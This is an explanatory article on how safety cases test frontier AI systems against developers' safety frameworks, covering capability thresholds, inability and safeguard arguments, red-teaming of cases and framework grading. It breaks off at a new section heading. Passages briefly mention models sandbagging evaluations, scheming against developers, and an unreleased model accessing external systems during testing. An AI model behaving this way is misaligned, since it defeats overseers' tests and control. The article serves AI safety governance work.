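# Using safety cases to test whether a frontier AI system meets the thresholds in its developer's safety framework

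## What a safety framework sets and what a safety case adds

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, together with the tools, safeguards and access rules around it. Many companies that build these systems have a safety framework, a published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards those risks require. The framework covers all of the company's frontier systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that one of those systems is safe enough in a stated setting. Developers can use a safety case to test a system against their framework. They write out why they think the system satisfies the framework, other people try to show that the argument fails, and someone with authority decides whether to go ahead with the system.

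Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. Four more have since joined them, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The text of the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits signatories to assign roles and resources to the work and to report on it publicly, except where publication would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. Law now also covers some of this. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in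 Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### What a framework settles in advance

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two core components of a safety framework. The company defines in advance the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue without more protection, and it commits to adding that protection or stopping if a model meets them. These conditions are usually capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires further safeguards. A full framework contains more than these two components, and *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides its contents into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance.

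According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. They differ in how they define their thresholds, how often the company tests, how much room it leaves between a test result and the threshold, and what it promises to do in a bad enough case. Some companies commit to deleting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and others only to pausing development.

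Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold for biological weapons. The company will not release a model that could substantially help a person without laboratory training to make one, unless safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. It now wants to offer a new model to anyone who opens a free online account. Its testers report that the model answers questions on laboratory methods about as well as a graduate student, gets stuck on long experimental protocols, and refuses most openly dangerous requests. The framework alone does not settle whether the company can release the model. Somebody still has to explain what "substantially" and "acceptably" mean in this case, and why the test results put the model on one side of the threshold.

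Such wording can leave a company a lot of discretion. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. They concluded that it encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capability for unintentionally enabling severe harm and allows the chief executive to release even more dangerous ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as more than 1,000 deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The analysis covers the framework's text, so it is not evidence that OpenAI released anything it should have held back. But if the analysis is correct, a company could fully comply with its framework and an outsider would still not know whether a given release was safe.

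If the company in the example wrote safety cases without a framework, it would choose its standard of safety for each model separately, after seeing the test results. It might argue this year that its model helps a would-be attacker no more than a university textbook does, and next year that a stronger model helps only slightly more than this year's. Each argument could be sound, yet the company could end up accepting a level of danger that it would have rejected at the start. Fixing a threshold before training guards against this. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, similarly attributes the value of frameworks to developers specifying thresholds, tests and mitigations before they develop a model.

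### A method from nuclear power, aviation and defence

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's spread to criticism of the older approach in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had long meant obeying specific rules of product design. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. A safety case makes the developer do that work, starting from the presumption that the system is unsafe and persuading the reviewer otherwise. Aerospace, defence and railways adopted the method, as did makers of self-driving cars more recently. The UK Ministry of Defence requires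 a safety case from all its contractors, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before it licenses the facility.

In these industries, a system has to be acceptably safe in a particular setting. Nobody can show that anything is absolutely safe. *Trusta* (2023), a paper on software for checking safety cases, gives the example of ordinary house bricks, which are dangerous when used wrongly. A large part of writing a safety case is therefore defining how the system will be used.

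Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, doubt that AI researchers use safety cases the way established industries do. In those industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they decommission the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. They object that in much of the AI literature, the developer starts with a finished model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and concludes that the model may be deployed. They would want a case to cover earlier choices too, such as changing a model's training to limit what it can do with biological or chemical weapons.

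If AI developers skip most of what aerospace engineers do, then the record of safety cases in aerospace is weak evidence of how well safety cases will work for AI. This objection is less serious when a safety case is used only to check one system against a framework, because that check is useful even if it comes late. Buhl and colleagues recommend starting the case during development, partly so that the developer learns early which claims it won't be able to support.

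### The four parts of a case

A safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch all four for an imaginary system, but warn that their sketch only illustrates the form and might not be sufficient for any real system. The imaginary system is similar enough to the running example to use here.

The scope defines the system the case covers and the conditions under which the case lapses. The model has a trillion parameters, the company trained it with 10²⁶ computing operations, and anyone with a free account can use it through the company's servers. A second AI system monitors activity and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. Better prompting and better surrounding software can make a released model more capable, so the company allows for a year of expected gains of that kind and for some further training. It must prepare a new case if the gains exceed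 that allowance or the further training exceeds 10 percent of the original computing effort.

The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, which is a rate of one such event in ten million years. Objectives need not be this exact. Makers of self-driving cars often require the car to be at least as safe as a human driver, and Buhl and colleagues expect early AI safety cases to rely on qualitative objectives or on stand-ins for risk such as capability thresholds.

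The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, usually as a tree. The top-level claim is the single statement that the whole case is meant to prove. In the example, it might be that the model, on free accounts and with monitoring, does not pose an unacceptable biological risk. The company could rest this on three claims: that a model below the framework's threshold cannot add an unacceptable amount of risk, that this model is below the threshold, and that no improvement within the allowance would push it over the threshold. Each of these claims needs its own support. To show that the model is below the threshold, for instance, the company has to show that its tests cover the difficult steps in making a weapon and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. A reviewer checks whether the lower claims, if true, imply the one above, and whether the evidence makes them believable.

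Evidence consists of the observable facts that support the claims at the bottom of the tree. Buhl and colleagues list a report on how the company identified risks, the results of consulting experts on which levels are dangerous, an evaluation report with the script that ran the tests, a report from outside attackers, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. A company could include the same evaluation report in its ordinary release documents, but in a safety case the writer has to state which claim the report supports and why it is enough.

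### Staying below a threshold, or having the safeguards above it

"Meeting a threshold" can mean either that a model has become dangerous or that it has passed a safety check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that has done much of the work on safety cases for AI, uses the phrase in the second sense. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues on AISI's website, describes checking whether a system meets the safety thresholds in a developer's framework. In many other discussions, a model that meets a threshold has the dangerous ability. It is clearer to say that a model reaches a capability threshold and that a developer meets the framework's conditions.

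A developer can meet the framework's conditions in two ways. If its model stays below the threshold, the developer makes an inability argument, which is that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. If the model reaches the threshold and the developer has the safeguards the framework requires at that level, the developer makes a safeguard argument, which is that the protections around a capable system reduce the risk enough.

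Inability arguments and safeguard arguments need different evidence. The testers in the example found that the model refuses most openly dangerous requests. This helps a safeguard argument, since refusal is one of the protections, but it gets in the way of an inability argument. A model that declines to answer may still be able to, so the company would need to test a version without the refusals. A case that switches between the two arguments can seem stronger than it is, because nobody has properly measured the model's ability or seriously attacked its refusals.

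Buhl and colleagues expected in 2024 that early safety cases would argue mostly from inability, and that these arguments would stop working as models crossed successive thresholds. AISI's first account of its plans, published that year, similarly said that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. It expected much more capable models to need other kinds of argument. Developers can no longer rely on inability as easily, at least in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal testing.

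### What the case does for the framework

Buhl and colleagues give safety cases three roles in relation to frameworks. One is to document that the developer has followed its framework for a specific system. For the company in the example, this only means writing down which tests it ran, what the results were and why they put the model below the biological threshold.

A safety case also lets a developer make commitments about outcomes. Nobody can list today the exact safeguards that a model three generations from now will need, but a developer can promise that its safeguards will be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk. That promise means little if the developer alone judges what is sufficient, but it gains some substance once the developer must produce a written argument that others can challenge. Two developers had moved in this direction by 2024. AISI noted that Google DeepMind's framework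 included a protection level called "safety case with red team validation", and that Anthropic's sketch of its policy for more dangerous models included what it called affirmative cases.

Writing a safety case also requires a developer to state its framework's assumptions. A developer that releases every model below its thresholds assumes that these models are safe to release. The assumption may be correct, but many developers have not stated it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observed in a November update that frameworks often do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact.

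Buhl and colleagues conclude from this last role that proof that the developer followed its framework does not amount to a safety case, because a safety case is about outcomes and the framework might be wrong. The writer must also justify the framework by explaining why following it avoids unacceptable risk. In the example, the writer must argue that a model below the threshold cannot add an unacceptable amount of risk, a claim that a compliance report would leave out.

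An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that ten people with the will and the means to attempt a mass killing use the model each year, and that the model, although below the threshold, raises each one's chance of success by one in ten thousand. That adds about 10 × 10⁻⁴, or one in a thousand, to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. The limit in the sketch was 10⁻⁷, so the added risk is ten thousand times what the company's own objective allows, even though the company has followed its framework. To stay within the limit with ten such users, the model could add no more than one in a hundred million to each one's chance, and a test of laboratory knowledge could not detect a difference that small. The company would instead have to argue that far fewer such people exist, that other obstacles stop them, or that the limit is unrealistic and some other objective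 is defensible.

A developer can avoid this work by making the capability threshold the objective. The case is then easier to write, but it shows only that the model is on the permitted side of the threshold, without arguing that the threshold is in the right place. The examples in the AISI post are closer to this simpler kind of case. In them, a developer writes a case to make sure an upcoming system meets the commitments in its framework, and may send the case to a third party for red-teaming. That seems a reasonable first use, provided nobody cites the result as proof that the system is safe.

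### When a case fails and the framework has to change

If the company cannot make its safety case, the obvious response is to hold back the model's release or add safeguards. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants safety cases to affect the framework too. His proposal, Frontier Safety Policies Plus, contains three commitments. First, the company would write a case for each new system at set milestones, at least before further development, before internal use and before release. After release, it would show that the case still holds if the system operates outside its original scope. Second, it would regularly update the framework to reflect what the cases contain and how much confidence they support. Third, it would act on the cases, ideally by promising not to scale up or deploy any further until a case shows that the system is safe.

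Pistillo gives an example that he stresses is hypothetical. Anthropic's framework prescribes a set of protections, the ASL-3 Security Standard, once a model reaches certain thresholds. A team writing a safety case for a system that can do AI research on its own might find that, as capabilities have advanced, this standard no longer reduces the risk enough. The system would then comply with the framework, but the framework itself would be at fault.

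Feedback from a safety case could also weaken a framework. Pistillo has in mind frameworks that become stricter when a case is weak, but a company under commercial pressure could instead raise the threshold until the argument succeeds. Whether feedback improves a framework therefore depends on who must approve the revision and whether outsiders can see both versions.

Pistillo considers the objection that safety cases may never give enough confidence to support such decisions. He cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that frontier companies have less than a 20 percent chance of producing high-assurance cases and are unlikely to pause if they cannot. He also reports that a growing number of researchers already regard safety cases as a failed experiment. No frontier company had published one when he wrote in early 2025. Pistillo replies that companies could phase in the commitment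 to act on safety cases, and that written safety arguments would improve frameworks even if they gave only low confidence. This approach would preserve what companies learn from writing the cases but give up most of the restraint, because a company would not be bound until it was able to comply.

Pistillo argues that frameworks would still have a use even if safety cases one day gave something like mathematical proof of safety, because a case cannot forecast capabilities that do not exist yet or commit a company to a response in advance. This seems right, and the same limits apply to imperfect cases.

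Events other than a safety case can also lead a developer to change its framework. eWeek reported that after the incident in its cyber testing, OpenAI tightened its controls on research systems, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its safety rules. By that account, the company learned of the weakness from a model's behavior. Pistillo's scheme is meant to find such weaknesses earlier, through a written safety case.

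### Writer, red team and decision-maker

The AISI post describes a process with three parties. A writer produces the safety case and sends it to a red team, which looks for flaws in it. The red team either rejects the case and returns it with feedback, or approves it and passes it to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can also reject it and send it back, or approve it and make the decision. Red-teaming a safety case means trying to show that its argument fails. This is different from attacking the model to make it misbehave, although a successful attack on the model can defeat a claim in the case.

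In the running example, the red team might notice that the company tested its model with refusals still in place, so the low scores do not show that the model lacks the capability. The red team returns the case to the writer, who tests a version without refusals. The scores rise but stay under the threshold, and the red team accepts the revised argument. The decision-maker, perhaps the board, must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, which the red team did not have to do. It could still refuse, for instance because the scores are now close to the threshold.

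Some of the parties can be outside the company. Buhl and colleagues describe the same sequence of production, review and decision, and point out that in some industries a regulator both reviews the case and decides on it. AISI thinks cases are most useful for now in companies' internal decisions, and can imagine developers sharing them with third parties later. It also sees uses after release. If someone posts a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) on social media, the response team can check whether the case already allowed for it, and judge from that whether the existing safeguards are still enough.

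AISI acknowledges in its post that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", because nobody knows how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe. Some of the gaps concern method, such as which notation suits AI, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and how far an argument or test result for one system applies to others. Others are open problems in machine learning. Researchers do not know how much they can rely on capability tests, whether their elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) succeeds, or whether future models might deliberately underperform (sandbagging). *Safety Cases*, the paper by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues behind the post, presents the method as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and support the Seoul commitments, and outlines a research agenda.

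For now, AISI works with safety case sketches and templates. A sketch is a best guess at the argument for one particular system, with assumptions where the evidence does not exist yet. A template is a rough argument that a developer can fill in for its own system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is a sketch for a method in which AI models help humans supervise other AI models. AISI works at this level of detail because a detailed sketch of part of a case is easier to check for holes than a general assurance.

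Buhl and colleagues advise developers to start writing safety cases anyway, because practice will improve the methods, and advise decision-makers not to rely on them until the methods are more robust. They also hold that nobody should deploy a sufficiently advanced system until an adequate case for it is possible. This advice is consistent, but it is uncomfortable for a company whose model has just reached a threshold. The model is presumed unsafe until someone argues otherwise, and nobody can currently write the full argument. If the company releases the model anyway, it is relying on what Pistillo calls a "best-guess" safety case, whose main merit is that other people can see the guess and dispute it. They can only do so if the case makes a definite claim, and how to specify the top-level claim is the first item on AISI's list of open questions.

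## Turning a framework's threshold into a claim about one system

A company writes its capability thresholds for models that do not exist yet, so the wording has to be general. The top-level claim of a safety case is about one existing system, and reviewers can only test it if it is specific enough to turn out false. The writer turns the threshold into such a claim by replacing each general term with a specific one. How many terms need replacing depends on the framework.

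### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A separate threshold for novel weapons covers systems that a well-funded team could use in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Another covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how an AI company trains the systems' successors. There is also a threshold for AI that automates research or dramatically speeds it up.

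OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) links the rewrite that began in August to Astra, a forthcoming model that had come close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI still classified Astra under the existing levels, and concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that it had reached Critical. The company explained that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

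Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In its September 2025 framework, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale.

A model could reach one of these weapons thresholds and not another, even though they sound alike. Suppose a model helps a novice grow a known pathogen but gives no useful help with spreading it. On the wording alone, the model has reached OpenAI's threshold, which concerns only creating the threat. It may be below Anthropic's, which includes using the weapon. Whether it has reached Google DeepMind's depends on an estimate of how much harm would follow. "Below the biological threshold" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the framework.

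### The document each company writes

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the protections in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The August 2026 *Risk Report* is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developer did not intend) contains eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. But the report covers several models at once, so readers have to work out which claims apply to each one.

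Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are sufficient. This division roughly matches the one between inability arguments and safeguard arguments. Someone still has to write the sentence that joins the two reports and applies them to a particular release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had added safety cases to this process and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

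Google DeepMind carries out a safety case review before it releases a model that has reached one of its capability levels. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that have reached its levels for machine-learning research. A model below every level does not need a review, but the company has argued in a published safety case that its models cannot scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims against their developer's wishes.

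Anthropic's policy also contains something close to a ready-made top-level claim. For known weapons, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights. Anthropic has dropped an earlier promise to pause, but it commits to maintaining a list of protections, including access controls and classifiers (programs that detect dangerous exchanges). It expects these to satisfy the recommendation but does not guarantee it, and a company could maintain every protection on such a list and still be unable to make the argument.

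### Converting a threshold step by step

The company in the running example wants to offer a new model on free accounts and hopes to show that the model is below a threshold, such as Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. It might first claim that the model cannot significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Two reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about whether this is true, because each has a different system, attacker or disaster in mind.

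The writer can begin by defining what "the model" includes. Users get the weights together with tools, memory and safeguards, each of which changes what they can do. With web search, the model can look up a protocol it never learned. With memory between conversations, a user can spread one project over weeks of harmless-looking questions. Because the company is arguing from inability, its definition includes the tools and memory but leaves out the refusals and monitoring. If it were arguing from safeguards, it would include them, and would also have to address theft of the weights, because a thief could run them without the monitoring.

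Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows why this boundary matters. The company treats the threshold as reached if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus on 10 November that it had reached this threshold, based on its expectations for future models. In documentation dated a day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached it, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The prospectus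 describes where the company's research is going, so a safety case for Mythos 5.2 could not take its top-level claim from it.

The claim next defines "people with basic technical backgrounds" as individuals, or teams of up to five, with no qualification above an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a very different attacker, such as a program with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities, so tests on students would be poor evidence about such a team. The claim must also specify the deployment, including how people reach the model. A claim about free accounts does not cover employees, who may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product.

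The claim needs to specify a scale of harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives no number for known weapons. For novel weapons, it has in mind events at least comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions of people. The company in the example uses the figure of 1,000 deaths from OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Its claim is harder to defend than one with a pandemic-scale threshold, because help with a much smaller weapon is enough to refute it.

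"Significantly" needs an amount and a baseline. The company sets the limit at double the chance of success that the same novice would have with the internet and the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold also uses 2023 models as a baseline. A fixed date matters because if the company and its rivals each compared their new models with whatever the others had released the month before, every release could look harmless while the help available to an attacker kept growing. Ten releases that each raised the chance of success by a fifth would multiply it by about six, though none of them alone would come near to doubling it.

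The claim also needs a period, since the model may improve after release, and a decision that it supports. The evidence might justify offering the model through the company's own servers and be far too weak to justify publishing the weights, which nobody could later withdraw. The finished claim is a good deal longer than the threshold:

> For twelve months from release, version 2.1 of the model will not more than double the chance that a person or a team of up to five can make and release a biological agent that kills at least 1,000 people, compared with the same people using the internet and the best AI models of 2023. None of these people has more than an undergraduate science degree. The model has web search, code execution and memory between conversations, and runs without its refusals or monitoring. This claim supports only the decision to offer the model on free accounts.

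If the wording were "causes severe harm" instead of "kills at least 1,000 people", reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Suppose testers find that the model helps students produce a toxin that could kill about twenty people in a building, but gives them no useful help with anything that spreads from person to person. A reviewer who considers twenty deaths severe would reject the claim, while one who has a pandemic in mind would accept it. Further testing would not settle the disagreement, because they agree about what the model can do. Neither would have made a mistake, and the company could cite whichever reviewer it prefers.

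A different danger is that the writer can choose exact definitions to fit the results. The claim above doesn't cover a team of six or somebody with a master's degree. A company that had seen worrying scores from postgraduates might limit its claim to undergraduates for that reason. It can reduce this suspicion by fixing the definitions before testing begins, and a red team should ask for proof that it did.

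### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The finished claim limits what the model could help somebody do, but not how many people would try. A risk threshold instead limits how likely and how large the harm can be. For example, the 2024 sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to 10⁻⁷ a year.

For small probabilities, the risk a model adds in a year is roughly the number of users, times the share who would attempt an attack that year, times the amount the model adds to each attempt's chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in ten million would attempt a mass killing each year, and that the model adds one in a thousand to the chance of success. With 100 million people on free accounts, the added risk is 10⁸ × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³, or one in a hundred per year. If the company offers the same model only to 200 vetted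 biologists, it is 200 × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻³, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per year, which is within the limit. The model has the same capability in both cases, so a capability threshold cannot distinguish between them.

The second result could easily change, though, because it depends on a guess about how much the model would help a trained biologist, which is hard to check. A biologist would probably make better use of the model than a member of the public. If the model raised a biologist's chance of success by one percentage point, the risk would be 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the release would be over the limit.

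Past experience does not help much either. Ten years without an attack would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26 percent. Ruling out yearly probabilities above 10⁻⁷ at the same confidence would take about 30 million years without one. Anyone who claims to be under such a limit is relying on a model of how attacks happen, with estimates for each step. This is a good reason for companies to prefer capability thresholds, which they can at least test. But showing that a capability threshold is in the right place requires some of the same estimates.

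A legislature or regulator has a better claim than the company to set a figure like 10⁻⁷, because the figure determines how much risk of death the company may impose on people who never agreed to it, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer. Whether a system stays under the limit is a technical question, and weapons scientists, intelligence agencies and the company's testers each know part of the answer. A legislature or regulator could also limit the combined risk from all systems. If a hundred systems were each just inside the limit, their combined yearly probability would be about 10⁻⁵, and no single developer can decide how to divide a smaller total among them.

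Anthropic makes a related argument in its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, and that third parties with authority over all the relevant developers should ideally decide whose safety arguments are adequate. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that would let regulators block a release, or even internal training, if they judge the risk unacceptable. Such a law would give regulators the authority to set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, which no safety-case writer now has.

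### How graders scored the frameworks

A safety-case writer who looks to the framework for these definitions will often not find them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks for the organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised March 2026). They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

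The graders also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 percent, the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve companies.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low totals are not surprising in a young field. They graded whether the text contained a commitment, so a high score would not prove that a company keeps its promises. Some of the scoring was subjective, and the standard came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the graders. We also can't infer from the study how Anthropic's July 2026 policy would score.

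All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, meaning the most risk they will accept. They often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without tying them to anything measurable. A company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it decides how many safeguards are enough, but outsiders cannot see it or notice when it loosens. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which the graders warn could weaken standards collectively. Borrowing from a rival's framework would not solve the problem, because risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes risk tolerance, has the lowest peer ceiling.

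Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. They work from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. If a company has overlooked a danger, its framework will have no threshold for that danger, and someone who writes a safety case from the thresholds will overlook it too.

### Finding the hazards before writing the claim

This is close to the main complaint of Feakins and colleagues, the safety engineers whose critique of AI safety cases appeared earlier. They argue that a safety case should grow out of risk management, in which engineers identify the hazards, assess and control the risk from each, decide what level is acceptable and document the results. If engineers skip that work, they risk what the field calls "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to believe.

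In the running example, the writer began with a threshold about novices making weapons. An engineer would begin with the service on free accounts and list the ways it could contribute to a disaster. The list would include the novice attacker, but it might also include a trained scientist who uses the model to solve the one problem holding up an attack, and a well-meaning student who follows a flawed protocol and accidentally releases a pathogen. The claim above covers neither the scientist nor the student, so the company could prove it without reducing either risk. The writer could use the list to widen the claim, or at least to state what it leaves out.

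Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how AI researchers build arguments. They note that one published outline for cyber risk gives no argument for why its evidence is enough to support the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. They also criticise Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for systems with low capability. They think a more capable and less well understood system depends more on the organisation around it.

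People who write AI safety cases have some replies. Feakins and colleagues grant that Buhl and colleagues touch on safety work throughout a system's life and that Hilton and colleagues discuss risk assessment. Unlike an aircraft engine, a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so an attempt to find every hazard might never end. Thresholds let a company concentrate on a few dangers that would be catastrophic.

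Feakins and colleagues seem to be right that hazard analysis has to come first, unless the case only checks a system against its framework. A company could also say that it identified the hazards when it wrote its framework and need not repeat the work for every model. That argument is hard to accept while the frameworks' median for risk identification is 16 percent. Even a thorough framework would not cover hazards that arise from one system's particular tools, such as memory or access to a laboratory's ordering system.

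### OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits

OpenAI now wants some thresholds to apply to every developer. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 and, according to Anews, written in part by its chief executive, Sam Altman, sets out two principles. One is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which can change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The other is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thinks the test for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the model. It complains that it makes costly safety decisions, such as its pause in training and evaluation in September, without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

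OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations to locate the thresholds. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. Lower values mean better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

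Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but writes that he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating such models and red-teaming their safety cases by the time these models are first used. He also proposes a common limit that developers would promise not to cross until they can monitor AI behavior well enough, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Unlike a list of dangerous capabilities, a limit on perplexity could apply before anyone has thought of the danger. But nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which value, as Pachocki acknowledges, so any limit would be partly a guess.

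He also concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories, because they train on different data and test on different text. The figures he published come from OpenAI's internal codebase, which its competitors presumably cannot test their models on. Differences in how models divide text into tokens also distort the comparison. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 200 for each. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their averages are 0.8 and 1.0. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's figures, but it reflects no difference in ability. Developers could remove this distortion by dividing by the number of characters, but they would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

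Microsoft's AI chief has also objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is more favourable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that its competitors can use.

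The larger difficulty for a safety case is that perplexity describes the underlying model and leaves out most of the system. Pachocki notes that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The same is true of giving it web search or a memory. The company in the example could add all three to its model without changing the score, even though its top-level claim might then be false. If developers agreed on a perplexity limit, it could still determine when a developer must produce a safety case. Pachocki has not proposed a value or a date for the first limit.

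## Arguing that a system stays below a capability threshold

The company in the running example now has a falsifiable claim that, for twelve months, its model will not more than double a novice's chance of making and releasing a deadly biological agent, even without refusals or monitoring. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean giving the model to would-be attackers and counting the attacks. The company instead makes an inability argument. It works out what help an attacker would need, finds safe tests that require the same skills, tries hard to get the model to pass them, and argues from the model's failures that it could not help an attacker enough to make the claim false.

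*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is an early template for making this argument about cyberattacks. It dates from a time when developers relied largely on inability arguments, and some of its remarks about what models can do are out of date. Its structure still works, and most of it also applies to biology.

### From a threat to a test score

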